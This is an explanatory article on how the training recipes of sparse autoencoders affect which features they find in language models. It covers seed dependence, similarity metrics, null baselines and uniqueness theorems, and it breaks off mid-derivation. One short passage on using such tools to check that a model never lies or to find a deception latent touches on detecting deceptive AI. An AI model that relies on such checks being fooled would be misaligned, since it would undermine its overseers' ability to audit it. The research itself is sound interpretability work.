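# How the training of interpretability tools shapes what they find in neural networks

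## What does a sparse autoencoder do, and how can its training affect what it reports?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break the internal activity of a larger network into parts a person can understand. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs. Researchers have used them to make many published findings about the inside of language models, including the discovery of a unit in one of Anthropic's models that activates on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Because an SAE is also a trained model, its random starting weights, its loss and the fixes for problems during its training can each change which parts it produces.

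A sparse autoencoder works on a language model's activations. When the model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token (a word or a piece of one). This list is called an activation vector, and a vector of n numbers marks a point in n-dimensional space. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron. Many neurons are hard to interpret, although they look like the natural thing to study. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

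The usual explanation is superposition. On this account, a feature, meaning a concept or property that the network represents, corresponds to a direction in activation space (a fixed pattern across many neurons), and the network holds more features than it has dimensions by letting the directions overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand, with three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, at strength 2, measuring the resulting vector along each direction gives 2, −1 and −1. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into 2, 0 and 0, which are the correct strengths, so two dimensions have carried three features. But if two features are active at strength 2, each reads as 1. If all three are equally active, they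 cancel to the zero vector, which no method can distinguish from the case where no feature is active.

Superposition therefore works when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that very small networks learn to use superposition during training, but added that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

If a large network does store its features this way, its neurons respond to mixtures of features, and researchers have to find the directions that represent individual ones. This is an old problem called dictionary learning. Given many vectors, the task is to find a large set of directions such that each vector is a sum of only a few of them. Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs over stronger algorithms partly because an SAE can train on billions of examples, and partly because they worried that a stronger method might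 find features that the network itself cannot access. An SAE has roughly the same form as one of the network's own layers, so it should have roughly the same ability to extract features. That is a reasonable guess about the network, and it is built into the tool before training starts.

Three papers from 2026 challenge the premise that neurons are unreadable. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, and estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job when positive and negative activations are treated separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in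 *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons form as sparse a set of units as an SAE's features do. If these results hold up, some layers can be broken into readable parts without training a separate tool. But many of the best-known SAEs operate on the residual stream, the running sum that layers read from and add to, and the results help less there because its entries are not neurons.

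### The equations, and one vector worked through

An SAE consists of latents. Latent $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$ and a bias $b_i$, which decide when it fires, and a decoder direction $d_i$, which it adds to the reconstruction. For an activation vector $x$, the latent's activation $f_i$ and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ are

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

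where $c$ is a fixed offset. The set of all decoder directions is the dictionary, and it is normally far larger than the dimension of $x$. When Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the language model Llama 3 8B, they used 131,072 latents for activations of 4,096 numbers.

Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder and the biases together to lower a loss, averaged over a great many activation vectors:

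$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the latent activations and pushes most of them to zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the factor $\|d_i\|$, the length of the decoder direction, an SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to compensate, which would leave the reconstruction and the number of active latents unchanged. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this version of the loss on Claude 3 Sonnet. Other recipes fix every decoder direction at length 1, and some drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

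Neither term refers to anything the network does with $x$ afterwards. The SAE learns from the activations alone.

Take a two-dimensional activation, $x = (3, 4)$, and an SAE with three latents, no offset and $\lambda = 0.1$. All three decoder directions have length 1.

| Latent | Encoder vector | Bias | Before ReLU | Activation | Decoder direction | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 0 | −1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
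| 2 | (−1, 1) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | −1 | 4 | 4 | (0.6, 0.8) | (2.4, 3.2) |

The reconstruction is the sum of the last column, (2.4, 3.7). It differs from $x$ by (0.6, 0.3), so the squared error is 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45. The activations add up to 4.5, so the penalty is also 0.45 and the loss is 0.90. Two of the three latents fired. A researcher would collect the texts on which latent 3 fires strongly, look for what they have in common, and name the latent after it.

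Training would go on to lower that 0.90, and it could do so in more than one way. Latent 3 alone at strength 5 reconstructs the activation exactly, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Latent 1 at strength 3 and latent 2 at strength 4 also reconstruct it exactly, but this uses two latents instead of one.

### What goes into a recipe

Everything that someone chooses about an SAE's training makes up its recipe. The main items are these:

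- The data and the length of training. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used 8 billion tokens for their main experiments, and Korznikov and colleagues used 500 million.
- The scaling of the activations before training. It looks like bookkeeping, but a given $\lambda$ means nothing without it, as Templeton and colleagues note about their own value of 5.
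- The dictionary size.
- The sparsity rule and its strength. Researchers usually describe the outcome by L0, the average number of latents active on one input.
- The optimizer, learning rate and batch size, along with any warmup, which means raising a setting gradually from a low value.
- The starting weights, and the seed that fixes the random draw. Many recipes start the decoder as a copy of the encoder.
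- What happens to dead latents, those that have stopped firing. Bricken and colleagues resampled them: every so often they reset the encoder weights of dead latents to match inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Other recipes add an auxiliary loss to revive them.

Papers generally do well at reporting an SAE's size, sparsity and results, namely L0, the share of dead latents, and explained variance (the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces). Templeton and colleagues report three SAEs of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, with L0 below 300, at least 65% of variance explained, and 2%, 35% and 65% of latents dead, respectively. They refer the reader to a separate note for the full training details. Paulo and Belrose give the data, sparsity rule, optimizer, batch size and how they initialized the decoder. Their methods section omits the learning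 rate, warmup and dead latents, though they released their code and the trained SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues are more thorough and even describe how they drew the starting directions, probably because their experiment depends on it.

So readers will most likely have to look in the code for the schedules, the repairs and the starting weights. Omitting these details matters because training can produce different dictionaries. The loss has many local optima, points from which no small change lowers it further, and the recipe determines which one a run reaches.

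### Network, text or tool

Suppose an SAE has a latent that fires on legal citations. The network may compute something about legal citations. The latent may instead come from the text run through the network, since a corpus full of court opinions produces a cluster of similar activations whether or not the network uses the similarity. Or the latent may be a tool artifact, meaning that the SAE's recipe produced it and a different recipe would have divided the same activations differently.

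Bricken and colleagues conceded that their learned units "could in theory represent structure in the training data alone", so they checked whether the units affected the network's output. One latent fired on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. When they set this latent to zero and ran the rest of the network, its predictions of Arabic text got worse. The SAE never had access to those predictions, so this is independent evidence that the network uses the latent's direction.

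A causal effect from removing a latent is weaker evidence that the latent's direction is one of the network's own units. If the network in the example above used the two coordinates for separate purposes, removing latent 3 would disturb both and so show a causal effect, even though (0.6, 0.8) would be a mixture that only the SAE represents as a single unit.

The choice of text can also mislead the human reader. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an early language model. The sentences that most strongly activated one coordinate supported three confident but incompatible descriptions, one for each collection of text the sentences came from. Annotators found a pattern in the top sentences for 80% of the coordinates and 82% of randomly chosen directions, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences. A sensible-looking list of top examples is therefore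 weak evidence of where a direction came from, and many latents are named from such lists.

Researchers can test how an SAE's training affects its findings by holding the network and the text fixed, changing part of the training recipe, and checking whether the findings stay the same. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same network with the same settings and the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed for the starting weights. On Llama 3 8B, two such SAEs shared only about 30% of their features.

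Latents have no fixed order, so reordering them doesn't change what the SAE computes, as long as each encoder vector stays paired with its decoder direction. A finding therefore survives if the second SAE has a close enough counterpart anywhere among its latents, and researchers have to choose the threshold. If a latent has no counterpart, the list of latents depended on the tool, but the latent may still represent something real. The network may have more features than one dictionary can hold, so that each run learns a different subset. Paulo and Belrose found that many of the latents not shared between seeds were quite interpretable. It is also possible for a latent to survive because both training recipes have the same bias.

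### Two views of what an SAE finds

How much that matters depends on what one thinks SAEs are for. On one view, a network uses a definite set of features, and a good enough SAE recovers them. This ambitious hope motivates much of the work. With a complete list of a model's features, researchers might be able to check safety properties, for instance that the model never lies. On the other view, which Paulo and Belrose favor, an SAE gives "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", one of several, as a map may divide a country by river basin or by county. Bricken and colleagues called themselves agnostic about which view is right, but they took the similar units they found in two separately trained networks as a sign that features "have some existence beyond individual models".

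If SAEs recover the network's own features, then the lack of a deception latent in a large, well-trained SAE is some reassurance. If they instead divide up the network's activations more or less arbitrarily, it is very little reassurance, because another SAE might have such a latent. It is also possible that SAEs recover some of the network's features and divide up the rest more or less arbitrarily.

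Low reconstruction error does not, in general, show that an SAE has found the right latents. In the earlier example, either one latent or two reconstructed the vector (3, 4) with zero error. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states the classical condition that rules out this ambiguity. It depends on the smallest set of dictionary directions in which one is a linear combination of the others. If that set has more than 2m members, no vector has two different exact descriptions with m or fewer active latents. In the example, the smallest such set has three members, so descriptions with one latent are unique but descriptions with two are not. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that for some dictionaries, a second SAE with the same decoder directions meets the same error bound while assigning different sparse activations. This is an existence result,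 so it may not apply to every trained SAE.

So far we have taken the dictionary as given, but an SAE has to learn it too. Following a derivation by Chanin and colleagues, Shi and colleagues describe a family of dictionaries for two features whose directions are at right angles, where the second feature occurs only when the first does. Suppose the first is "begins with S" and the second is "is the word *short*". An SAE can give each feature its own latent. It can also keep the first latent off on the word *short* and have the second latent add both directions there. These two solutions, and every blend between them, reconstruct every activation exactly, so only the sparsity penalty distinguishes them. On the word *short*, the latent activations add up to 2 in the first solution and 1 in the second (about 1.41 if direction lengths count, as in the loss above). Within this family, the sparsity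 term therefore favors the second solution, in which the "begins with S" latent does not activate on *short* even though the word begins with S.

Shi and colleagues therefore distinguish three claims: that one can read a feature's value from the activations, that one has recovered its direction, and that the network acts through it. The first view of SAEs needs the last two, and a high explained variance establishes neither. To compare explained variance with the recovery of directions, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some of them active far more often than others. They trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, each with the correct dictionary size and sparsity. All four reached an explained variance of 0.71, but one kind recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three recovered between 7% and 9%.

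## How much do the features change when only the random seed changes?

In published comparisons, two SAEs that differ only in their seed share from 30% to more than 90% of their latents. The figure depends on the sparsity rule, the dictionary size, the length of training, and which of several definitions of "shared" the researchers use.

### Comparing two dictionaries

Researchers usually compare two latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose two tiny dictionaries, A and B, have three latents each, with these similarities:

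| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The simplest method finds the closest latent in B for each latent in A. The average cosine similarity of these pairs is the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS), here (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.50)/3 = 0.78. But A1 and A2 have the same closest latent, B1, and nothing in A is close to B2. Matching each latent in B to its closest latent in A instead gives (0.95 + 0.30 + 0.50)/3 = 0.58.

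One-to-one matching avoids this problem. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the pairing with the highest total similarity while using each latent only once. In the example it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for an average of 0.58. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, use this average as a score for whole dictionaries, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC):

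$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left|\cos\!\left(a_i,\, b_{\sigma(i)}\right)\right|$$

Here $m$ is the number of latents and $\sigma$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. With more than two runs, the score is averaged over all pairs of runs.

Other groups set a threshold, usually 0.7, and report the share of latents that have a match above it. In the example, closest-latent matching gives two out of three and one-to-one matching gives one out of three. On real SAEs, the two methods give almost the same result. Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same share from both, and Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the two sets of matched latents overlapped by 98%.

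Requiring the encoder to match as well probably makes more difference. Paulo and Belrose match latents once by decoder and once by encoder, and count a latent as shared only if both matchings give it the same counterpart, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Most other groups use the decoder alone, which can only give the same figure or a higher one.

PW-MCC is an average similarity, so it can differ from the share of latents that two SAEs have in common. If half of the latents match perfectly and the other half match at 0.6, the PW-MCC is 0.8, but only 50% of the latents are shared at a threshold of 0.7. That threshold is not demanding, since it allows an angle of about 46 degrees. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised it, the number of latents that counted as reproducible fell for every kind of SAE they tried, though the ranking of the kinds stayed the same.

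### The score that chance would give

Two dictionaries of random directions still have a mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) above zero, because the score uses each direction's closest match among many candidates. The value of this random baseline is easy to derive to leading order.

Fix one unit vector in $d$ dimensions and draw $m$ random ones. The cosine between the fixed vector and any random one has mean 0 and variance $1/d$, and for large $d$ it is close to normally distributed. The chance that it exceeds some value $t$ is therefore about $e^{-dt^2/2}$, leaving out factors that change more slowly. Among $m$ random vectors, about $m\,e^{-dt^2/2}$ exceed $t$. The largest cosine should lie near the point where this number falls to one:

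$$m\,e^{-dt^2/2} = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{d}}.$$

For a dictionary of 16,384 latents trained on 768-dimensional activations, $2\ln m$ is 19.4 and the null is $\sqrt{19.4/768}$, or about 0.16. Including the neglected factors lowers it to about 0.14. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derived a more exact formula that agrees with measured baselines to within 0.03% for dimensions from 128 to 1,024.

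The score expected by chance depends heavily on the dimension. With the same 16,384 latents in 128 dimensions, chance alone gives about 0.35, which would be clear evidence of agreement in 768 dimensions. The share of latents with a match above a threshold doesn't have this problem, because a random match above 0.7 in 768 dimensions is so unlikely that the share expected by chance is effectively zero.

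*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* recommends reporting each stability score next to its own null. It also treats comparisons between pairs of runs as statistically dependent. Nine runs give 36 pairs, but each run appears in eight of them, so error bars that assume 36 independent measurements are too narrow.

Exceeding the null is only weak evidence that two SAEs share latents, though. The null assumes that all directions are equally likely, but SAEs trained on the same activations could both favor the directions in which those activations vary most. That would raise their similarity even if they had no individual latents in common.

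### How many latents come back

Paulo and Belrose did their most detailed work on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of its sixth MLP, the part of a layer that contains the neurons. These were TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest activations on each input. Two SAEs trained with different seeds shared 42% of their latents, compared with 30% on the much larger Llama 3 8B. The paired latents fell into two groups, near-duplicates and pairs with little in common, so the threshold mostly separates real matches from leftover pairs.

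They then trained seven more SAEs. The share of latents that appeared in only one run fell from 58% with two runs to about 35% with nine. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that goes to zero, which suggests that some latents would have no counterpart however many SAEs were trained. This is an extrapolation from nine runs, however.

The overlap between seeds also depended on the training setup. It fell with a larger dictionary or a larger k and rose with longer training. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty had more overlap than TopK SAEs did.

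Gerasimov and colleagues trained many more SAEs, running 96 TopK SAEs on the layer 7 residual stream of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents and k = 64, and was trained on the same billion tokens in the same order. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other 95 runs. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. By this definition, 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

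They also compared sparsity rules on the same layer with the same dictionary size:

| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
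| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

BatchTopK keeps an average of k latents per input across a batch, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets activations below it to zero.

The L1 SAEs in the table are the most stable but reconstruct worse than TopK SAEs at a similar L0, which Gerasimov and colleagues read as a trade-off. The sparsity rule also affects stability in a way that reconstruction quality does not account for. The L1 SAE with 91 active latents and the TopK SAE with 32 explain almost the same share of variance, but the TopK SAE has about nine times as many unstable latents. JumpReLU at 93 and TopK at 80 explain the same share of variance, and TopK has three times as many unstable latents. In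 both comparisons, however, the more stable SAE uses more latents per input.

Results also vary a lot from one network and layer to another. With 16,384 latents, the unstable share was 21.9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 and 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B. Making the dictionary four times larger cut the GPT-2 figure to 8.8%, but at layer 7 of Pythia-160M it raised the unstable share from 6.2% to 46.8%. The finding that larger dictionaries agree less therefore holds only in some settings.

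### Which latents fail to come back

The features that change with the seed are mostly ones that rarely fire. Song and colleagues matched latents between two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and grouped the pairs by how often they fired. Pairs that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent pairs. In the GPT-2 runs, unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. However, Paulo and Belrose found a significant number of unmatched latents that fired more often than the latents present in all nine runs.

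Unstable latents also tend to respond to different things than stable ones do. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe what each latent responds to. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the unstable descriptions and 32.0% of the stable ones. Typical unstable latents fired on words starting with "Tro" or "wr", while typical stable ones fired on reflexive pronouns or constructions like "so as to". Given only the descriptions and some labeled examples, GPT-5 correctly classified 88% of latents as stable or unstable.

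To find out whether unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set groups of latents to zero and measured the effect. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents are less active. Removing the unstable latents barely lowered the explained variance and only slightly worsened GPT-2's next-token predictions. Removing the smaller set of stable latents did considerably more harm to both.

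This is good evidence that stable latents account for most of the reconstruction, but weaker evidence that unstable latents are useless. A latent that fires rarely has little effect on any average, even if it matters a great deal on the inputs where it does fire. When the same group built a dictionary out of stable latents from many runs and trained it briefly, some latents drifted towards less reproducible directions, so these directions seem to help with reconstruction.

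Some of the latents that don't reappear when the seed changes are also quite specific. One of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A language model using that description could tell where the latent fired with 86.5% accuracy. Its assigned counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on stray characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. The seed may therefore not matter much for a summary of what a layer mostly represents, but it can determine whether a search for one rare concept succeeds.

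### Longer training helps, up to a point

An SAE's reconstruction stops improving long before its dictionary settles. Liu showed this on a small transformer that was trained to do arithmetic modulo 113 and whose activations have 128 numbers. The reconstruction loss leveled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), when agreement between seeds was still indistinguishable from chance. For TopK decoders, that agreement, measured by MMCS, kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and leveled off at 0.73, which is 2.44 times the random null.

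Liu found the same separation on Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. On one layer of the largest model, dictionaries of very different sizes all reached scores between 4.3 and 4.7 times the null once they had trained for long enough. SAEs had seemed to become unstable above a certain dictionary size, but this limit disappeared with more training. These multiples are not comparable with the 2.44 on the small transformer. Because no score can exceed 1, the highest possible multiple is about 3.3 on the small transformer, where the null is about 0.30, and above 7 on the Pythia layer.

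*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports a similar pattern for SAEs trained with limited computing power on a stored set of activations. Reconstruction could appear to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the null. Longer training made the decoders more similar, but agreement on when latents fire and what they do in the network lagged behind. A high decoder score can therefore overstate how alike two SAEs are. Liu found that resetting dead latents causes a brief jump in MMCS unrelated to learned structure, so a rising score can also mislead.

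Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether seed dependence comes only from stopping training too early by varying the length of training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell quickly at first and then flattened out at about 8%. The stable share was still rising at the end, but more and more slowly. So some of the disagreement in published comparisons comes from short training, but in this setting at least, training on a thousand times more data did not remove the rest.

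### The seed compared with other choices

The choice of training text can matter more than the seed. On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, two TopK SAEs with 12,288 latents that differed only in seed matched on about 55% of their latents, judged by the closest decoder direction. SAEs trained with the same seed on different text matched on 6% to 29%. The match was lowest between an SAE trained on simple children's stories and one trained on a broad web collection, and highest between two SAEs trained on broad collections. Because these SAEs shared a seed, they presumably started from the same weights, so the comparison may understate the effect of the text.

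Changing the sparsity had an effect closer in size to that of changing the seed. For SAEs trained on web text, 55% of latents still had a match when k went from 16 to 32, and 43% did when it went from 16 to 64. The result for dictionary size depends on the direction of the comparison. In a dictionary of 3,072 latents, 89% had a match in one of 12,288, but only 26% of the latents in the larger dictionary had a match in the smaller. Many of the larger dictionary's latents would inevitably go unmatched, because it has four times as many.

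*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) is more optimistic about how well features hold up when the data changes. They trained SAEs on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, using five different selections of text. Between 26% and 59% of decoder directions had a match at 0.7 in an SAE trained on another selection. The baseline, principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, never got above 15%, so the SAEs were picking up more than the overall shape of the data. Even so, at least two-fifths of each dictionary had no match when the text changed.

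A shared seed can also create agreement between SAEs. Balagansky and colleagues found good matches between latents in SAEs on neighboring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose later learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that these SAEs had all started from the same seed, and concluded that the good matches probably depended on this.

### Why the published figures conflict

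According to Paulo and Belrose, earlier studies of GPT-2 found that more than 90% of latents were shared between seeds. One of these studies was *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024). Paulo and Belrose say their own figures differ because the earlier SAEs had fewer latents and used a ReLU with an L1 penalty instead of TopK.

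The second reason, the L1 penalty, looks much stronger. Braun and colleagues started with 46,080 latents, and about 26,000 were still alive in the standard SAE they examined most closely. That isn't small compared with the GPT-2 SAEs of Paulo and Belrose, which should have had roughly 28,000 latents, based on the ratio of latents to dimensions they report. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were highly stable in the GPT-2 comparisons by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues. But an L1 penalty isn't enough to ensure agreement, since Braun and colleagues also used one on SAEs trained to preserve the network's output instead of its activations, and those were not robust across seeds.

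Song and colleagues' results appear to contradict Paulo and Belrose, who found TopK SAEs inconsistent and L1 SAEs more consistent. On Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs reached a PW-MCC of 0.82, the highest of seven types, while their SAEs with an L1 penalty reached only 0.47.

For TopK, part of the gap comes from comparing an average with a share, and from the extra requirement that encoders match. These can't explain all of it, because the average similarity in Paulo and Belrose's Pythia runs was also lower than the 0.82 that Song and colleagues reported. It was 0.72 for pairs on which both matchings agreed and 0.33 for the others, so the overall average must be below 0.72. Differences in training recipe probably explain much of the rest. Song and colleagues used half as many latents, and they reported the most consistent of six values of k from 20 to 640, which was 20. Paulo and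 Belrose found that small dictionaries and small k both increase overlap. However, Song and colleagues trained on far fewer tokens, 500 million against 8 billion, which should have lowered their consistency. Their 0.82 came from a recipe chosen for consistency, so it shouldn't be read as typical of TopK SAEs.

Dead latents are the most likely explanation for the low score of the L1 SAEs. PW-MCC averages over the entire dictionary, and a latent that dies early has little chance to move away from its random starting direction. Song and colleagues note that many latents in their L1 SAEs fired very rarely or not at all. If half of the dictionary matched at the random level of 0.14 and the live latents matched at 0.8, the score would be 0.47. Song and colleagues don't report the share of dead latents, so this calculation shows only that dead latents could lower the score this much. Gerasimov and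 colleagues used an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents, and their L1 SAEs were by far the most stable.

The score of 0.47 also came from the strongest penalty that Song and colleagues tried on Pythia, so a stronger penalty might have produced a higher score. Recomputing the PW-MCC over live latents alone would be an easy way to settle the question.

### Why runs disagree

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the loss's many local optima. They add that TopK may increase it because the output jumps when one latent replaces another among the k largest. In a TopK SAE, a latent that isn't among the k largest for an input adds nothing to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error doesn't train it on that input. A small initial advantage can therefore determine which latent represents a pattern.

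On its own, that would only change the order of the latents. For the dictionaries themselves to differ, several different sets of directions have to reach nearly the same loss. This can happen when the dictionary is the wrong size. Song and colleagues built artificial data from known features and trained TopK SAEs on it. With 80 latents for 800 true features, the average similarity was 0.75 to the true features and 0.60 between runs, because no run had room for everything. With 160 latents for 80 features, the SAEs recovered the truth well, at 0.95, but agreed with each other only at 0.77. There were now several near-duplicates for each feature, and these varied from run to run. (The gap looks larger than it is, since the 0.95 averages only the best 80 matches and the 0.77 averages all 160 latents.)

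Both situations probably occur at once in a language model. Song and colleagues simulated this by making some groups of features much more common than others, as words are in natural language. The SAEs gave common groups more than their proportional share of latents and rare groups too few. This fits the finding that rare latents are the least reproducible.

Alternatively, two runs may find the same region of activation space but divide it differently. Any two directions in a plane that don't lie on one line can be combined to reach every point in it, so many sets of latents can describe the plane equally well. An SAE needs at least three directions to cover the whole plane, however, because its activations cannot be negative.

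Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 of them independent random directions and confined the other 20 to a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features at equal strength. Across seeds, TopK SAEs recovered the 80 features almost perfectly. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true features poorly. But the subspace these latents spanned was similar from run to run, with similarity well above the random baseline.

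The classical uniqueness condition from the previous section explains the result. With eight active features, it requires every set of 16 or fewer directions to be linearly independent. Any three directions in a plane are dependent, so the condition fails by a wide margin.

The unstable latents in GPT-2 show some signs of the same thing. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated that the decoder directions of unstable latents effectively fill 59% to 65% of the 768 available dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable latents. The main directions of the space filled by one run's unstable latents also described the unstable latents of other runs well.

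But 59% of 768 is still about 450 dimensions, far more than the two dimensions of a plane. The artificial example proves that basis ambiguity can produce unstable latents, and the GPT-2 measurements are compatible with that explanation. However, unstable latents mostly respond to fragments of words, and the network may keep information about spelling in a limited part of the space, which could also explain the measurements. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that basis ambiguity causes every unstable latent.

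*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect such ambiguity in real networks. Many concepts vary continuously, and their activations lie along curves or surfaces instead of single directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the activations for the days of the week form a loop. When Bhalla and colleagues moved an activation along the path from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, so the shape affects what the model computes.

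An SAE can represent a loop with a few latents that together span the plane containing it, or with local detectors that are each active on one stretch of it. Nothing fixes where the stretches begin, so one run might have a latent for Monday and Tuesday where another has one for Tuesday and Wednesday, and both would reconstruct the loop equally well. The two runs would score badly on any comparison of individual latents, even though they represent the same loop. In practice, Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs tend to mix the plane-spanning and local solutions.

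### When theory guarantees a single answer

Some theorems rule out such differences between seeds under strong conditions. Song and colleagues adapt one by Hillar and Sommer (2015) to TopK SAEs. Suppose two SAEs reconstruct the data perfectly with k active latents, both dictionaries meet the classical uniqueness condition, and the data include a sufficiently varied collection of activation patterns. Then the two dictionaries are identical, apart from the order and scaling of their latents.

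Real SAEs don't meet these conditions. The theorem requires zero error, but the TopK SAEs on GPT-2 left about 10% of the variance unexplained. The theorem also uses a collection of $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ patterns, which is about $10^{133}$ for 16,384 latents and k = 20. No corpus comes near that number, though the theorem doesn't show that so many are necessary. Song and colleagues therefore treat high scores on language models as empirical evidence of approximate agreement and claim no formal guarantee.

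Bhalla and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for curved concepts. Suppose a concept lies in a k-dimensional subspace and k latents span exactly that subspace. An idealized encoder will then consistently use those latents if the reconstruction error is small and the largest similarity between any two directions in the dictionary is below $1/(2k-1)$. That limit is 0.33 for a plane and 0.2 for a three-dimensional subspace. Even a random dictionary of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions contains a pair with a similarity of about 0.22, which exceeds the limit for three dimensions. The theorem also guarantees only the subspace, so two SAEs could both satisfy it with different directions inside that subspace.

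Peng and colleagues study the case where the dictionary is too small to hold every feature and the fit is only approximate, which is closer to real use. They assume that every activation is exactly a sparse sum of "atomic" features, and that the training data have no pair of features in which one never occurs without the other. Under these assumptions, they prove that any dictionary with a loss within a constant factor of the best possible must contain every atomic feature that occurs often enough compared with the total frequency of all those that don't fit in the dictionary.

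Under the theorem, every run that trains well enough must contain the same common core, whatever its seed, but the rest can differ. Experiments show roughly this pattern, with frequent latents stable and rare ones not. The guaranteed core is small, though. If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, the core grows only with the square root of the dictionary size, which for 16,384 latents is 128 times an unknown constant. In simulations, Peng and colleagues found that SAEs recover many more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

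They also examine pairs like "begins with S" and "is the word *short*" from the previous section, which break the assumption about pairs because the specific feature occurs only together with the general one. Write $a_1$ and $z_1$ for the direction and strength of the general feature, and $a_2$ and $z_2$ for those of the specific one. For any $\lambda \geq 0$,

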